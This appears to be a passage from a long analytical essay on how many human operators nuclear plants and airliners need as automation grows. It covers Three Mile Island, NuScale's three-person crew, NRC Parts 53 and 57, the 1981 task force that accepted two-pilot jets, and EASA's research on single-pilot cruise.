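Designers usually let equipment handle the first part of an accident alone, so that operators don't have to diagnose it correctly in the first confusing minutes. German safety standards set this period at 30 minutes. Some newer designs extend it to 72 hours.

### The US staffing rules

The US rules are in section 50.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Paragraph (k) requires a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Paragraph (m) sets the size of the crew, using numbers the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 1983. A plant with one running reactor needs two operators and two senior operators, who are licensed to direct the others. A plant running two reactors from one control room needs three operators and two senior operators. Each fuelled reactor must also have its own licensed person at the controls.

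These numbers suit the plants American utilities were building at the time, which had one or two large reactors per control room. The table has no entry for a control room with more than two reactors.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to lower it, and the reactor shut down automatically, all within about eight seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water poured out. A light on the control panel went off because the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators wrongly took this to mean that the valve had closed.

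After about two minutes the emergency pumps started automatically, as designed. The operators soon cut the flow sharply because their instruments showed a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and they had been trained never to let it fill completely. In fact, steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the tank while the core was losing water. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor, and more than 100 alarms sounded in the first minutes. Later the operators also switched off the main cooling pumps, which had begun to shake.

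The top of the core boiled dry, and about half of the core melted. The leak lasted more than two hours, until a newly arrived supervisor had the crew close a second valve. Little radiation escaped, but the reactor never ran again.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The automatic system had responded correctly, and the operators had overridden it. They were not unusually careless, since operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back the emergency cooling after a similar valve stuck open eighteen months earlier. The Davis-Besse operators found the fault in about 20 minutes, and their reactor was running at only 9% of full power. Nobody had passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

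The NRC concluded from this that operators needed to understand the plant better, not that they should lose the ability to turn off emergency cooling. From January 1980 it required every plant to have a shift technical advisor, a person with a science or engineering degree and training in accident analysis. *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (Doane, 2021), a paper by the NRC's executive director for operations, describes the advisor's role as helping the shift supervisor work out what was happening, without touching the controls or giving orders. The NRC also required more simulator training, raised the pass mark for operators' written exams, and made plants install a display that summarised the reactor's safety. Plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first identifying the cause.

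The NRC meant the technical advisor to be temporary. Plants could drop the post once operators were better qualified and control rooms better designed, but the agency never defined how much better. In 1985 it let plants combine the job with a senior operator's, and in 1989 it reaffirmed that the advisor was worth keeping. Every operating US power reactor still had one on shift in 2021, partly because the advisors were useful and partly because the NRC had set no criteria that a plant could meet to remove the post.

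### NuScale and the crew of three

NuScale Power, a company in Oregon, gave the NRC a reason to develop such a test. It designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors, called modules, all run from one control room. Each module would produce 50 megawatts of electricity. Under the existing rules, the plant would need up to 12 people at the controls, or one for every 50 megawatts. A single 1,000-megawatt reactor needs only four licensed operators, or one for every 250 megawatts.

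In 2015 NuScale proposed six licensed operators for the whole plant. The NRC accepted this after a simulator test and wrote the number into its proposed rule certifying the design. In 2020 the company asked to reduce the crew to three, two of them senior operators, with no technical advisor. That would mean 200 megawatts per operator, still slightly less than at a large reactor.

NuScale could ask for so few because its safety analysis does not rely on operator action in any design-basis accident, the kind a plant must be built to withstand. According to Doane, automatic equipment can keep each module safe for at least 72 hours, even if some of it fails. For rarer accidents, in which several safety systems fail, analysts found only two important human actions, both simple enough for one operator to do from the control room.

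Shaver's *NuScale Power, LLC Submittal of the Approved Version of NuScale Topical Report* (2021) includes the NRC's evaluation of the test that followed. NuScale put crews of three in a simulator of the 12-module control room and gave them three scenarios that included automation failures. In the first, a reactor core was damaged. In the second, one module had a severe accident while other things went wrong in another. The third affected every module at once, and the crew had to shut them down by hand. Observers recorded whether the crews finished each task in time, how heavy their workload was, and how well they understood the state of the plant.

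The crews completed every task except one piece of administrative work in one trial. It had no deadline, and they had put it aside to deal with a fault. NuScale reported that workload was high at some points but acceptable overall. NRC staff watched recordings of the trials and approved the plan in May 2021.

The test had some safeguards against bias. NuScale chose participants from an earlier test by availability and location, without considering their previous performance, and only 3 of the 20 events had come up in their training. The test was easier than real operation in one respect, because all three operators started in the control room, although the plan lets one be elsewhere on the site. The NRC asked about this and accepted that the remaining two could handle any urgent task.

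The sample was also small. The evaluation mentions two crews, so if each ran every scenario once, there were six trials. Even if the crews succeeded in all six, their failure rate in such emergencies could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence, since 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. A test of this size can reveal that a crew is plainly too small, but it cannot show that failures are rare. The stronger evidence for the crew of three is that the reactor requires so little operator action. The NRC's approval depends on this. It applies only while the analysis credits no operator action in design-basis accidents and the important actions in rarer ones remain few and simple. A more powerful module that required more operator action would need a new evaluation.

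NRC staff dropped the technical advisor for similar reasons. In existing plants, the advisor checks several instruments to judge whether the core is covered, cooled and contained. NuScale's displays do this automatically and direct operators to the right procedure. Most of the advisor's remaining tasks duplicated the supervisor's, and the second senior operator could offer another opinion. Doane notes that if no procedure covered a situation, the crew would have time to call in outside engineers.

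NuScale's case supports the link between credited actions and crew size, because the crew shrank as the reactor came to depend less on people. But if credited actions were the only reason for having operators, the number of operators for design-basis accidents would have fallen to zero. The company never asked for zero, and the NRC tested only whether three were enough. The three would still have routine work, such as starting and stopping modules, and one of them would be in charge of the emergency plan. Nobody has yet run a NuScale plant, so the crew of three had not been shown to work outside a simulator when it became eligible for certification.

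### Part 53 and reactors that do not rely on people

In March 2026 the NRC announced Part 53, a new set of rules for licensing reactors, according to *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. Owners can use Part 53 instead of the older rules. It divides plants into two classes according to whether they depend on human action to limit an accident. Plants that do are called "interaction-dependent-mitigation facilities", and their operators and senior operators need individual licences.

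Plants that do not are "self-reliant-mitigation facilities". eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* lists five conditions, all of which the design must meet:

- The plant stays within its basic safety limits without any credited human action.
- The risk assessment finds the same for the whole range of accidents it covers.
- No function needed for safety is assigned to a person.
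- The safety features keep working despite any credible human mistake, and nobody has to operate them by hand if equipment fails.
- The extra layers of protection, which guard against errors in the analysis itself, do not depend on important human actions either.

The fourth condition addresses what happened at Three Mile Island. A design that let operators stop the emergency cooling by mistake would fail it, even if the cooling started without them. NuScale's 2021 design might not qualify either, because its analysis still identified two important human actions.

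A self-reliant plant has "generally licensed" reactor operators. A general licence covers everyone who meets the conditions in a regulation, so they need not each apply to the NRC for a licence of their own. The rules still give them several duties, set out in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*:

| Activity | What the rules require at a self-reliant plant |
|---|---|
| Using the reactor's controls | Only a generally licensed operator may do it, apart from limited exceptions |
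| Using other equipment that could change the reactor's power | A generally licensed operator must be monitoring the plant |
| Loading or moving fuel in the core | A generally licensed operator must supervise and have no other duties, unless the reactor is designed to refuel while running |
| Breaking a licence condition in an emergency to protect the public | A generally licensed operator, at least, must approve it first |
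| Raising or lowering power to follow demand | An operator or an automatic system must be able to refuse an unsafe request |

The emergency power resembles an airline captain's right to depart from flight rules. It gives a person authority even at a plant whose safety case needs nobody to act, because the people who wrote the licence may not have foreseen the emergency. In the last row, by contrast, an automatic system has some authority of its own, since it may refuse a request for more power without involving an operator.

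Under Part 53, the owner proposes a staffing plan instead of following a fixed table of crew sizes. Once the NRC approves the plan, the owner must keep to it until the reactor has permanently shut down and its fuel has been removed. The owner can therefore justify a small crew more easily, but cannot cut the crew later simply because the reactor runs smoothly.

### Part 57 and microreactors

Microreactors, which produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, are the most likely candidates to run without anyone on site. Developers want to build them in factories and sell them to remote communities, mines or military bases. On 1 May 2026 the NRC proposed separate rules for them, known as Part 57, in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). To qualify, a reactor would have to meet criteria meant to limit the radiation an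 accident could release.

Under the proposal, an applicant could ask to run a reactor remotely or autonomously. NRC's *Proposed Part 57* also describes looser rules on how many operators a plant needs and how qualified they must be, to match their smaller role. If safety did not depend on operators, owners could design their own fitness-for-duty programmes, which cover matters such as drugs, alcohol and fatigue. The NRC would send inspectors when needed instead of posting them at the plant full time.

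Some critics think the rule would cover too many reactors. At a public meeting on 20 May, recorded in NRC's *Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking* (2026), one participant cited a letter making this objection. The letter came from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the NRC. Another participant objected that some limits were so strict that even low-hazard reactors might fail them. The rule's scope matters for operators because autonomous operation is easiest to defend for a reactor that can do little harm, and harder to defend for larger or more complicated designs.

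Someone else at the meeting asked whether protections against cyberattack would remain. A reactor that takes remote commands gives attackers a route that a local control room might not. The proposal requires a cybersecurity programme based on how much harm an attack could cause.

A presidential order told the NRC to issue the final Part 57 rule by 23 November 2026. On 28 October, gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. Part 57 was therefore still a proposal less than four weeks before it was due, and it is unclear whether the NRC met the deadline.

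The NRC is also revising the rules for larger reactors. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reviews 17 main provisions of a July proposal, on subjects from construction to fuel, and none of them changes the number of people in the control room.

### Law, cost, public opinion and surprise

US law prevents owners from removing operators, and this is the simplest rival explanation for why plants have them. It explains why removal takes years of paperwork and why a temporary advisor could stay for four decades, but not why regulators wanted operators in the first place. The Atomic Energy Act, the statute behind these rules, leaves the size of the crew to the NRC, and the NRC has changed its requirements when a new design gave it reason to.

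Canada has different rules but has also kept its operators. Its regulations require enough qualified workers to run a plant safely but do not set one number for all plants. Owners work out a minimum by analysing the events that would need the most people, then test it in exercises. Several Canadian stations run four large reactors from one control room, an arrangement that the American table does not include. Computers have directly controlled the power of Canadian reactors since about 1970, yet each reactor in these stations still has a qualified operator assigned to its panels. The wording of the US rules is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that operators stayed.

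Cost better explains why large plants, like refineries, kept their operators, because an owner who removed them would take a large risk to save very little. With five people per post at $200,000 each, the four posts that US rules require for one reactor cost $4 million a year. A 1,000-megawatt plant that runs 90% of the time and sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $315 million a year, so its licensed operators cost little more than 1% of its revenue. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, as much as 250 years of those wages.

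Staffing takes a larger share of revenue at a small reactor. At that price, a 5-megawatt microreactor earns about $1.6 million a year, and filling a single post around the clock would cost nearly two-thirds of that. Even at five times the price, which a remote community might pay, the post would take about an eighth of revenue. This is probably why the demand for unattended reactors comes from microreactor developers. But most of the savings from Part 57 would come from changes to quality assurance, the checks on how suppliers make and document parts. A participant at the May meeting asked how the NRC had calculated that these changes would account for 90% of the savings, which would leave at most 10% for staffing.

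There is less evidence that public opinion kept operators in place. The record of the May meeting lists about 30 questions and comments, on matters such as radiation limits, building near cities and security. None was an objection to a reactor without operators. But most of the people asking seem to have known the rules well, so they may not represent the neighbours of a future plant. The technical advisor post is also poor evidence for this explanation, since few members of the public would have heard of it.

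The strongest reason for keeping operators at a nuclear plant whose safety analysis does not rely on them is that they can respond to unforeseen events. This is also the usual argument for keeping refinery operators. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the equipment that removed heat from three of the four reactors at Fukushima Daini in Japan, a few miles from the plant where three cores melted. Control-room operators used other pumps to keep water flowing into the reactors. About 200 workers laid some 9 kilometres of heavy power cable by hand in little more than a day, and all four reactors were safely cool by 15 March.

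Most of those 200 people were not control-room operators, and they had hours to work. Their success is a good argument for having skilled people within reach and someone with authority to direct them, but a weaker argument for keeping a person at the controls of every reactor. A design that stays safe for 72 hours gives a repair crew time to travel, though for a microreactor in an Arctic village, 72 hours would be enough only if the weather allowed the crew to land.

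## Flight engineers and who decides the size of a crew

A reactor that stays safe for 72 hours can wait for help, but an airliner in trouble has only the people already aboard. Airlines have nevertheless reduced the cockpit crew to a pilot and copilot. According to Time's *Will two in the cockpit do?*, flying boats of the 1930s also carried a navigator, radio operator and mechanic there.

Manufacturers and airlines justified the smaller crews by workload, arguing that a third person was unnecessary if two could finish every task in time, even when something broke. The pilots' union replied that a third person was useful because the other two could normally manage without one.

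### The equipment that took over

Early long-distance radio needed a specialist who could tune the set and send Morse code. Once voice radio worked over long distances, pilots could talk to the ground themselves, much as telephone callers learned to dial their own calls.

Navigators worked out an aircraft's position over the ocean from the stars, the aircraft's speed and heading, and signals from distant radio stations. From about 1970, inertial navigation systems did this automatically. Their sensors measure the aircraft's accelerations, and a computer adds these up to find its speed and direction, then uses those to calculate how far the aircraft has moved from its starting point.

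The flight engineer began as a travelling mechanic. Pan American put one on its Latin American flights in 1933 because aircraft could be repaired at few airfields there, according to FAA historian Nick Komons in the agency's staff magazine, FAA World (1981). As aircraft grew more complicated, the engineer's job shifted from repairs to taking over some of the pilots' work. The twin-engine DC-3 had 188 instruments, levers and switches that needed attention, while the four-engine Constellation of 1946 had 629. Its maker gave 395 of them to the flight engineer, which left the pilots with 234, only 46 more than in a DC-3.

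On the jets that followed, flight engineers sat at a side panel and managed the fuel, electricity, hydraulics and cabin pressure. They opened valves and ran pumps to keep the fuel in the wings balanced. If a generator failed, they disconnected it and shared its load among the others. They also watched dozens of gauges for the slow drift that often precedes a fault.

Designers of two-pilot jets simplified these systems and automated much of what remained. An automatic controller adjusted the cabin pressure during the climb, and electrical relays switched loads away from a failed generator. Centralised alerts replaced most of the engineer's routine monitoring of gauges. On the Boeing 757 and 767, computers monitored the engines and other systems and displayed faults on a screen in order of urgency, holding back some minor messages during take-off. The pilots then worked through a checklist,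 taking over much of the engineer's work of dealing with faults.

### From weight to workload

US rules first based crew size on the weight of the aircraft. In 1948, after a series of fatal crashes, the Civil Aeronautics Board required a flight engineer on four-engine airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds at take-off. Weight was easy to measure but a poor guide to the crew's workload. The DC-4, which had been in most of the crashes, weighed 73,000 pounds, so the rule did not automatically require a flight engineer on it.

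American Airlines objected that its DC-6s had no engineer's panel, so the engineer would sit in a folding seat with nothing to do. The board had introduced the rule to relieve pilots of mechanical work, but it replied that the engineer could still serve as another pair of eyes.

The board did not say whether flight engineers should be pilots or mechanics, and the two groups' rival unions fought over the job. When jets arrived, some airlines avoided strikes by carrying both, which made a crew of four. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) eventually won the job for its members at most airlines, so it had jobs to protect when manufacturers proposed to eliminate the position.

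In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with a test of workload. A manufacturer now proposes a minimum crew for each type of aircraft and must show that this crew can operate it safely. The FAA considers how much each person has to do, whether they can reach the controls, and where the aircraft will fly. The test does not assess whether three people would be safer than two.

### The third pilot on the Boeing 737

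The Air Line Pilots Association adopted a policy in 1966 that nearly all future jet airliners must carry three pilots. The FAA certified the 737 for two pilots in December 1967, but labour arbitrators and union contracts put a third aboard at several airlines. The third pilot sat in a folding seat that an FAA inspector could claim without notice, so airlines could not assign that pilot any essential duties. An airline pilot quoted in the October 1981 issue of FAA World called the third pilot's role "the most nonproductive job in the aircraft".

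Airlines removed the third pilot from the 737 in different ways. Aloha won an arbitration in 1971, Piedmont and Frontier reached agreements with their pilots, and Wien Air Alaska went through a 21-month strike. Piedmont's pilots got higher pay and shorter hours in return. By early 1981 only United and Western still flew the 737 with three pilots. Since different airlines had flown the same aircraft with crews of different sizes, its technology alone could not have determined crew size.

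The dispute then moved to the DC-9-80, a longer version of an existing two-pilot jet. ALPA argued that three pilots were safer than two, but did not say that two were unsafe. Its president, J. J. O'Donnell, compared the third pilot to the backup systems that engineers build into aircraft. After the FAA certified the DC-9-80 for two pilots in August 1980, the union began a public campaign and threatened to stop work nationwide on 2 March 1981.

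President Reagan's new administration offered to appoint a task force, and O'Donnell promised that ALPA would abide by its findings. The task force had 120 days to do its work. Its members were former FAA head John McLucas, Fred Drinkwater of NASA, and Lieutenant General Howard Leaf of the Air Force.

### Testing a crew of two

The task force began with the FAA's test. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) describes how the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, used time-line analysis, in which engineers list the tasks in each phase of a flight, estimate how long each takes, and compare the total with the time available. For example, if a pilot has six minutes of work in a ten-minute approach, the workload is 60%.

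ALPA objected that an average can hide a peak. If 90 seconds of that work must be done within a single minute, the pilot cannot finish on time, even if the other nine minutes are easy. The method also counts visible actions but not mental effort, such as working out what an automatic system is doing.

The manufacturer and the FAA also ran a "mini-airline", in which their pilots flew the DC-9-80 on realistic routes for three days in a row, through busy airspace, by day and by night. The pilots practised handling equipment failures and the sudden incapacity of one pilot, while observers and cameras recorded them. The evaluators all judged two pilots enough. ALPA examined the daily logs and found numerous errors, although the workload had never been high, and asked how many more a harder flight would produce.

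McLucas and colleagues agreed that the methods had flaws but found no generally accepted alternative. ALPA had counted the duties in operating manuals to show that two-person crews had more work, but many of those duties came before take-off or after landing, when time rarely matters. The union also wanted each new aircraft tested with both two and three people. The task force rejected this because differences in training, personality and cockpit design would make the effect of crew size too hard to measure.

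Some pilots raised the more practical objection that airlines may fly with certain equipment out of order, including automatic equipment that had helped justify the smaller crew. The task force was satisfied with how the FAA had handled this for the DC-9-80 but recommended testing combinations of failures when certifying the crew of future aircraft.

### The accident record

The task force's staff collected 230 accidents involving scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them, labeled "crew-related" in the table.

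| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and it came mostly from passengers and crew hurt by turbulence on Boeing 747s. Three-person crews do better in the last row, but judging by the rates, their flights lasted about twice as long on average. Most accidents happen near airports, so a long flight adds many hours but little risk. The task force therefore preferred to compare rates per departure.

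The choice of which accidents to count could reverse the result. An FAA study had found a lower accident rate for two-person crews. When the task force applied the FAA's own criteria for excluding irrelevant accidents, it removed 50 more, and the two-person rate became slightly higher. Neither this revised analysis nor the task force's own data showed a significant difference in crew-related accidents.

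Other records gave ALPA some support. In voluntary reports to NASA, two-person crews described straying from their assigned altitude and being distracted more often than three-person crews did. In 37% of the near-collisions that a three-person crew noticed in time to act, the third person saw the other aircraft first. That is about the share expected if all three were equally good lookouts, but the reports cannot show whether a pilot would have seen the aircraft a moment later.

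Reported near-collisions were more common with three-person crews, at 25 per million departures compared with 15. The deadliest mid-air collision in the United States during the period, over San Diego in 1978, involved a Boeing 727 with three crew members and an off-duty captain in the cockpit. *Tensions, Trials, and Tribulations* (Kraus 2023) notes that it killed more people than any earlier civil aviation accident in US airspace.

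A third crew member can notice a danger without being able to make the captain act. In December 1978, a United DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its crew dealt with a landing-gear problem. The flight engineer had warned that fuel was low, but the captain, who had the authority to land, waited too long.

ALPA also wanted a third person in case a pilot fell ill. The task force found 59 cases of a crew member becoming incapacitated between 1971 and 1980, none of which led to a fatal accident. Some airlines already trained each pilot to take over if the other failed to respond properly to two spoken messages.

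On 2 July 1981 the three members unanimously concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that the FAA had certified it properly. They added that the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310 could be safe with a crew of two, and that safety did not justify a third person.

The task force found the two safety records "statistically indistinguishable" and concluded that two-person crews were "at least as safe". The data were too limited to establish the second claim. Even if the two groups had flown equally often, with only 74 crew-related accidents between them, one group's accident rate would have had to be more than 50% higher than the other's for the difference to be significant at the usual 95% level. The task force could easily have missed a smaller benefit from a third person. But two-person crews had made more than 19 million departures by then, which made it hard to argue that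 they were dangerous.

### The 757, the 767 and the cost of a third seat

Eastern Air Lines, the first customer for the 757, had agreed under union pressure to fly it with a crew of three, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Boeing had also planned to certify the 767 for a crew of three first and for two about seven months later. After the verdict, both aircraft entered service in the United States with two pilots, and Boeing converted early 767s it had already built with an engineer's panel. The American verdict did not bind Australian unions, and the Australian airline Ansett still took its 767s with flight engineers because of union demands.

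Airlines had been under pressure for years to drop the third pilot because of the cost. FAA World cites an estimate of $200,000 a year for each jet, or $10 million for a fleet of 50. Congress had deregulated the airlines in 1978, so United had to compete on price with airlines that flew the 737 with two pilots. An official of United's pilots' union said the extra pilot "put us in a very unfavorable competitive position".

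On 13 August 1981, six weeks after the task force's verdict, United's pilots ratified a contract that let the airline fly the 737 with two pilots and the 767 with whatever crew the FAA certified. The task force had not been asked to rule on the 737, so its verdict cannot fully explain that concession. Komons concludes that economics was forcing the third pilot out, though as the FAA's historian he worked for the agency that ALPA had been attacking. The mood may also have changed on 3 August, when more than 11,000 air traffic controllers began an illegal strike and the government moved to replace them, but Komons does not connect the strike to the contract.

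The task force better explains why the dispute over the new jets ended without a strike. ALPA had accepted the task force's authority in advance, so the union's leaders could give way without admitting they had been wrong about safety. ALPA later wrote that it agreed to two-pilot crews only after rigorous tests had proved them safe. The evidence was weaker than that, but it left the union without a convincing safety argument for keeping an expensive job.

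Keeping two pilots probably also helped. Either could land the aircraft alone, and both usually belonged to ALPA. The union gave up future jobs and slowed its junior members' promotion, but it kept members in the cockpit.

### Two pilots since 1981

Two-person crews soon became normal. Airlines worldwide had 39 two-crew jets in 1965 and 2,457 by the end of 1983 (Flight Safety Foundation, 1989). Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person. That record would have been very unlikely if overworked two-pilot crews had been a major danger.

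The record does not show that a third crew member would have added nothing to safety. Since 1981, airlines have added equipment that warns pilots of other aircraft and high ground, engines have become more reliable, and crews have been trained to question each other's decisions. These changes could have hidden a small loss of safety from removing the engineer. The collision warnings also did part of the lookout work for which ALPA had wanted a third crew member.

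Rare emergencies can still overload two pilots. In November 2010 an engine burst on a Qantas Airbus A380 shortly after it left Singapore and damaged many of the plane's systems. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, including two who were there to conduct checks, and the crew needed about 50 minutes to work through the computer's alerts before landing safely. Two pilots might have managed, but they would have had less help deciding which alerts mattered.

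ALPA now defends the two-pilot crew, which it once considered too small. The union's *Aviation's Safeguard*, which opposes single-pilot flying, calls two experienced, well-trained and well-rested pilots an airliner's "most vital safety feature".

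## Airline pilots and the proof of equal safety

The 1981 task force asked whether two pilots could fly a jet safely. Manufacturers now want one pilot to fly alone for part of a long flight. European regulators want proof that this would provide an equivalent level of safety, meaning that it would be at least as safe as flying with two pilots.

The two tests can produce different results for the same cockpit. If a lone pilot can finish every task with a little time to spare, the aircraft might pass the first test, but it would fail the second if two pilots have more time to spare and catch each other's mistakes.

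A test of equivalence places the burden of proof on whoever wants fewer pilots. Airline accidents are so rare that accident records cannot easily prove equal safety. To show with 95% confidence that fatal accidents happen less than once in 10 million flight hours, an airline would need about 30 million hours without one. A hundred aircraft, each flying 4,500 hours a year, would take 67 years to fly that many hours. Applicants therefore have to rely on analysis, simulators and experience with parts of the system.

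### Three ways to fly with fewer pilots

| Way of flying | Pilots aboard | Fallback if the pilot at the controls collapses | Position in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| eMCO | Two, one resting during part of the cruise | Automation, then the resting pilot | Not permitted |
| Single-pilot flight | One, from take-off to landing | Automation or a pilot on the ground | Permitted in some small aircraft |
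| Pilotless flight | None | Automation or ground staff from the start | Not permitted for airliners |

According to EASA, European rules require two pilots at the controls on commercial flights in any jet or any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. But some small jets, such as the HondaJet, are certified for one pilot, and private owners can fly them alone.

Regulators accept a lower level of safety in small aircraft partly because fewer people would die in a crash. For that reason, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, reject the simplest form of single-pilot flight, applying small-aircraft rules to today's airliners. They also consider training a flight attendant as a backup, but that person would need regular practice and have to be on every flight. A pilot on the ground could help instead, but assigning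 one to each flight would save nothing. A ground pilot shared among several flights would depend on a secure radio link and might know little about a flight when it got into trouble.

The remaining option is automation that can replace the pilot completely. If a lone pilot collapses just after take-off, the aircraft must detect it almost at once, keep climbing, select an airport and land. An airliner that can do this needs nearly all the automation of a pilotless one. The pilot would be aboard mainly to make decisions in situations the designers had not foreseen.

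### What the automation can already do

Automatic landing still needs pilots to choose the airport, extend the flaps and lower the wheels. Airbus went further in tests that ended in 2020, using cameras and image recognition to steer an A350. Six of the test flights each included five automatic take-offs and landings. FLYER describes an A350 taxiing, taking off and landing by itself while both pilots' hands hovered over the controls.

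Some small aircraft can land without help from a pilot. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, starts when a passenger presses a button or when it detects that the pilot may be unable to fly. It chooses an airport based on weather, distance and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes and stops the engines.

Autoland's first known use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system switched itself on and landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver. According to the operator, the two pilots aboard were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and chose to leave the system on. The flight is good evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft in an emergency, but it doesn't show whether the system can detect that a pilot is unconscious.

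An emergency system in a small aircraft is also easier to justify than a replacement for a copilot. If a lone pilot collapses and nobody else can fly, a system that works nine times in ten will save most of the people who would otherwise die. The same system would make an airliner more dangerous if it replaced a copilot who nearly always lands safely.

### EASA's study of solo cruise

EASA commissioned the largest study of eMCO from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. One used an Airbus A320 simulator to study sleepiness and boredom, and the other used an A350 simulator to study ordinary flying and equipment failures. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (June 2025) brought the results together in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* and concluded that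 nobody could yet demonstrate equal safety. Few pilots took part in the experiments, so the researchers could easily have missed differences between conditions.

A pilot aged 55 to 64 has an estimated probability of sudden and complete incapacitation of between 6.05 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or between once in 17 million hours and about once in a million. Rutten, Roelen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Report on pilot incapacitation management* that the lower figure is based on the general population's deaths from heart and circulatory disease and the higher one on hospital admissions, both adjusted for pilots' better health.

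Aviation doctors use a "1% rule" to decide how much medical risk a two-pilot crew can tolerate. It aims for no more than one fatal accident from incapacitation in a billion flight hours. The rule assumes that a collapse is dangerous only during the 10% of a flight nearest the ground, and that even then the other pilot fails to save the aircraft only once in 100 times. If p is the highest acceptable probability of incapacitation per hour, then

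p × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹, so p = 10⁻⁶.

A year has 8,760 hours, so this is roughly 1% a year. The assumption about the second pilot is cautious, since the second pilot failed only 1 time in 400 in simulator tests of simple incapacitation.

Without a second pilot or any automation that could land, every collapse would be fatal, and p would have to be 10⁻⁹. Even the lowest estimate for pilots under 45 is slightly higher than that. Automation could make it possible to meet that limit, but at the higher estimate for older pilots it would have to fail in no more than about one in 1,000 collapses. Engineers would need some 3,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate this by testing alone.

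In eMCO the second pilot is aboard but asleep, so there has to be another way to detect that the pilot at the controls has collapsed. In a 1971 simulator experiment, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and about 90 seconds on average, to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues want a monitoring system to do as well, but found none that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Cameras can measure closing eyelids but may work poorly with sunglasses or in dim light, and a system that checks for odd control inputs has few inputs to check during a quiet cruise. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but would find a collapsed pilot after 7½ minutes on average.

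That delay might not matter much, because the autopilot keeps flying in the cruise and a collapse is very unlikely to coincide with a serious technical failure. Simons (2025) argues, however, that a sudden collapse could still be catastrophic, because the pilot might not be able to wake the resting pilot in time. The danger is greatest when whatever causes the collapse also threatens the resting pilot. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, and the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time.

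Fatigue is much more common than collapse. The researchers analysed 6,300 responses to an online survey distributed through airlines and unions. Pilots who answered the relevant questions reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and many pilots were probably describing tiredness. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

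**Sleep inertia** is the reduced ability to think clearly just after waking, and earlier research found effects lasting up to 35 minutes. The experiment found no measurable effect on how well crews flew. Crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The pilots said it was hard to work as a crew again so soon. In the A350 simulator, most had trouble following a rule that the woken pilot must wait before helping, especially when that pilot was the captain.

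Two pilots constantly check each other's settings and decisions. In one small experiment, a pilot left alone during a simulated medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. A single error is weak evidence of how often this would happen, but it illustrates a kind of mistake that is hard for automation to catch, because the right choice depends on weather, distance and the patient's condition.

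Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet visits on average, but the solo period in the experiments lasted 150 minutes. The lone pilot has to stay belted in. If they cannot wait, the only other pilot may have to fly just after waking up.

Supporters of eMCO can point out that pilots already fly alone for short periods. European rules let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, then take 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies. But an eMCO rest would be much longer, and airlines would plan it as a normal part of the flight.

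### The weight of the European verdict

The manufacturers told the researchers that their aircraft would monitor the pilot at the controls and help the resting pilot catch up, but did not supply details of these systems. The study therefore could not judge how well they would work, so its conclusion applies to current cockpits and provides little evidence about future ones. Still, a manufacturer that must prove equal safety cannot expect approval if it withholds its evidence.

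The study also came closer to testing each task separately than to measuring overall safety. EASA's definition of eMCO allows improvements in one area to compensate for losses in another. A cockpit could be slower to detect a pilot's collapse but safer overall if it descended automatically after losing pressure and its pilots were better rested for landing. At the outset, EASA described the researchers' plan to add up such effects by giving each event a probability, but the final report compares the scenarios mostly in words and gives no total risk for either kind of crew.

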